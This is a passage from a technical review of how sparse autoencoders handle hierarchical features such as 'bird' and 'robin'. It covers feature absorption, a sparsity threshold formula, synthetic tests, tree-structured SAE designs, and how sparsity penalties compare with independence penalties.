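where $r_i$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $v$ and to the other children's $r$. The number $\alpha$ sets how much the children differ from what they share. If $k$ children are active, the activation is the sum of their directions. Let $\lambda$ be the price of each active latent.

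With one latent per child, the reconstruction is exact and the cost is $\lambda k$. With a single latent for $v$, the SAE pays $\lambda$ only once but loses everything specific to the children, which adds a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The shared direction is cheaper when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda < \lambda k$, that is, when $\lambda$ exceeds

$$\lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and about 0.31 with five. With only one active child, as in a picture of a single robin, the shared direction saves nothing, so the formula gives no threshold.

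A code that kept the hierarchy would have a latent for $v$ and another for each $r_i$. Its sparsity penalty would be $\lambda(k+1)$, which is always higher than the penalty for one latent per child. The objective therefore favors dropping the parent when $\lambda$ is below the threshold and dropping the children when it is above, and no positive $\lambda$ favors keeping both. Dependence between the children does not cause this. In Zhang and colleagues' synthetic data, each child is active independently of the others, and merging them still gives the SAE a lower loss if $\lambda$ is high enough.

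Across 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, the observed switch was always within 15% of the formula's prediction, with a median error of 2.6%. This check mostly confirms the arithmetic, because it used the same two codes as the formula. Trained TopK SAEs are a harder test, and they switched about where predicted in 12 of 16 cases. In the other four, which had the largest families, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own directions.

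The formula did worse on real SAEs. Zhang and colleagues took families of words, such as kinds of fruit, from the dictionary database WordNet and examined SAEs trained on Pythia-160m, a small language model. The test they had set in advance required a correlation of −0.6 or lower between a family's threshold and its degree of absorption. They found +0.41 and traced most of it to family size. They then developed another measure, which compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match the parent and the children. On families they had not used to develop it, the correlations were −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another. Random groups of words did not reproduce these correlations.

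The second result suggests that real SAEs reflect the structure of word families. It supports the threshold less strongly, because Zhang and colleagues chose the measure after the first one failed and defined the parent direction differently in each layer. The SAEs also had a fixed number of active latents, so they had no $\lambda$ to compare with the threshold.

### Tests with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from 16,384 known features. Of these, 10,880 belong to trees in which a child can be active only if its parent is, and no two siblings can be active together. Weaker random correlations also link features. The activations have only 768 dimensions, so the features' directions overlap.

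One test of five types of SAE, each with 4,096 latents, measured how well each latent detected its best-matching feature. The best type reached an F1 score of about 0.88, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Linear classifiers trained with labels on the 4,096 most frequent features averaged 0.974, so a linear method could read the information, but the SAEs did not fully separate it.

Matryoshka SAEs detected features best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. A Matryoshka SAE must also reconstruct each activation from its first few latents alone, then from successively larger groups. If the first group contains a "bird" latent but no "robin" latent, a "bird" latent that does not activate on robins leaves that group with a large error on them. The SAEs that reconstructed activations best, which choose their latents one after another, had poor latents. Better reconstruction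 did not mean a more correct representation, just as higher likelihood does not in a factorised model.

These scores do not show how much of the damage comes from hierarchy. The SAEs had a quarter as many latents as features, which by itself favors mixing features, and the overlapping directions add noise. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened only the random correlations, reconstruction generally improved and F1 fell slightly. They suspect that overlap and hierarchy, which they call "an even more extreme form of correlation", hid most of the effect. They also tested deeper trees, but a comparison with no trees would be more informative about gating.

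In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and varied how strongly pairs such as positive sentiment and science were correlated in the training data. They then trained several types of SAE on the activations of two language models and, for each concept, found the latent that correlated most strongly with it.

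An SAE design called SpADE kept its scores steady up to a correlation of 0.5, then got worse. Classifiers trained with labels followed the same pattern but scored much higher. Another design, the SSAE, stayed steady up to a correlation of 1.0. But SSAEs learn from the differences between paired inputs in which some concepts change, so their success is further evidence for weak supervision, not for sparsity alone.

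In this study, most latents responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over many latents, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to do as well as it could. Changing the best latent for one concept also changed unrelated concepts in the model's output. Correlation was not the main problem, because this happened even at low correlations. When the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.9, changes became more selective in four of the six combinations of SAE type and language model. None of the concepts was the parent of another, so the study does not cover absorption.

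### Hierarchies in real networks

Grandien and colleagues looked for hierarchies in SAEs trained on three image encoders. They linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was nearly always active when the child was. These links connected about a third of the latents in an ordinary TopK SAE and were often sensible, such as those placing kinds of bird under "birds". But for most SAE types, the hierarchies had only two main levels.

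Grandien and colleagues also describe a "soft" form of absorption, in which the parent stays active but gets weaker as the child gets stronger. Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption but remained prone to the soft form. The pattern was similar for all three encoders, so they attribute it to how SAEs are trained, and they suggest that a less sparse SAE with a consistent hierarchy might be more useful. Their method of drawing links probably understates ordinary absorption, because it does not link a parent to a child if the parent is often inactive when the child is active.

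*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the most optimistic results. It proves that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of the true features, starting with the most common. The result also covers hierarchies in which a parent is active whenever one of its children is. The theory allows each input as many active latents as it could need and counts only reconstruction error. Absorption therefore has no advantage, because a robin can activate both the parent and child latents without a penalty.

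Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on two text-embedding models, with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 latents and three hierarchies: word prefixes, places and species. The SAEs recovered every level best at one of the two largest sizes. Some parents disappeared at middle sizes and returned at larger ones. Earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues found instead that absorption got worse as SAEs grew. The results may differ because the studies allowed different numbers of active latents, a setting that Peng and colleagues stress must be chosen well. Peng and colleagues also count a parent as recovered if its F1 score is high enough, so a recovered parent could still miss some of its children.

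### Trees of latents

Other designs change how child latents count toward sparsity. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) attach a small SAE to every top-level latent. The small SAE runs only when that latent is active, and it activates one child latent. The limit on active latents applies only to the top level, so "bird" and its child "robin" count as one active latent instead of two, apart from a small additional penalty on activation strength.

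This design, called H-SAE, reconstructed activations from the language model Gemma 2-2B better than a flat SAE did and showed less absorption. It also had fewer duplicate latents for the same content in different languages. For an English sentence and its French translation, H-SAE's two sets of eight strongest latents differed by an average of 8.4 latents out of a possible 16, compared with 9.8 for the flat SAE.

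Grandien and colleagues got a much less favourable result for H-SAE on images than Muchane and colleagues reported. Child features were almost never more specific than their parents, so the tree had the right pattern of activity but little meaning. The two studies used different data and measures. Muchane and colleagues' evidence that the hierarchy is meaningful consists mainly of examples, such as "divorce" and "engagement" under "marriage".

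Cao and colleagues show that a tree of latents can look correct when it is wrong. One of their latents responds to times, such as "weekdays" and "morning", but is also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat". A latent for those political words therefore looks like its child. They propose requiring that a parent's direction also help reconstruct the child concept.

The Tree SAE lets a child latent fire only if its parent does, which rules out the absorbing code for any pair that the tree links. It also has to reconstruct the activation at every level, and it moves unused children to other parents during training. On the language model GPT-2 small, it found substantially more parent-child pairs that met both conditions than the other SAEs did. Its absorption score was similar to that of Matryoshka SAEs, and many of its latents never fired.

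### One preference or two

One reading of these failures is that independence penalties are a special case of a wider preference for codes without redundancy. "Robin" already implies "bird", so a code that records both is redundant. A VAE with a factorised prior penalises this redundancy in bits, and an SAE penalises it in active latents. Both penalise each latent separately, so the penalty is no smaller for a latent that the others already imply. This reading also explains why similar remedies help. A structured prior removes the penalty for encoding "not a robin" when there is no bird, and H-SAE removes most of the penalty for encoding "robin" when there is one.

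But sparsity also favours the wrong code when no factor is redundant. Cao and colleagues describe SAEs that learn a latent for "red triangle" instead of separate latents for "red" and "triangle". Suppose that half of all images are red and, independently, half show a triangle. Separate latents have a total correlation of zero and an average of one active latent per image. A code with latents for "red triangle", "red only" and "triangle only" averages 0.75 active latents, so a sparsity penalty would favour it. Its total correlation is 0.43 bits, so an independence penalty would correctly favour the separate latents.

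The two penalties are therefore different, but both score the correct code for a gated hierarchy worse than an incorrect one. Absorption is especially easy in a gated hierarchy because it needs no extra latent. The code for red triangles needs three latents instead of two, but "robin" and "other bird" just replace "robin" and "bird". SAEs show that removing the total-correlation penalty is not enough to recover a hierarchy, but not that the penalty is harmless. In the COFHAE ablation, changing only the form of the independence penalty made a large difference.

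This conclusion rests mainly on small calculations, and an experiment could test it. Sparsity responds to how often two features are active together, whereas total correlation responds to how dependent they are. Three pairs of features would separate the two:

| Pair | Both active | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "robin" | 1/4 of inputs | 0.31 bits |
| "Red" and "triangle", independent | 1/4 of inputs | 0 bits |
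| "Robin" and "sparrow", each in 1/4 of inputs | never | 0.12 bits |

If SAEs with spare latents fail on the first two pairs but not the third, the cause is joint activity; if they fail on the first and third but not the second, it is redundancy. A second test is to add a total-correlation penalty to an SAE, which should make absorption of "bird" more likely and latents for "red triangle" less likely. If a single preference caused both failures, the penalty would instead make both more likely or both less likely. Researchers could run both tests on known features with SynthSAEBench, which lets them set gating, exclusion between siblings and correlation separately.
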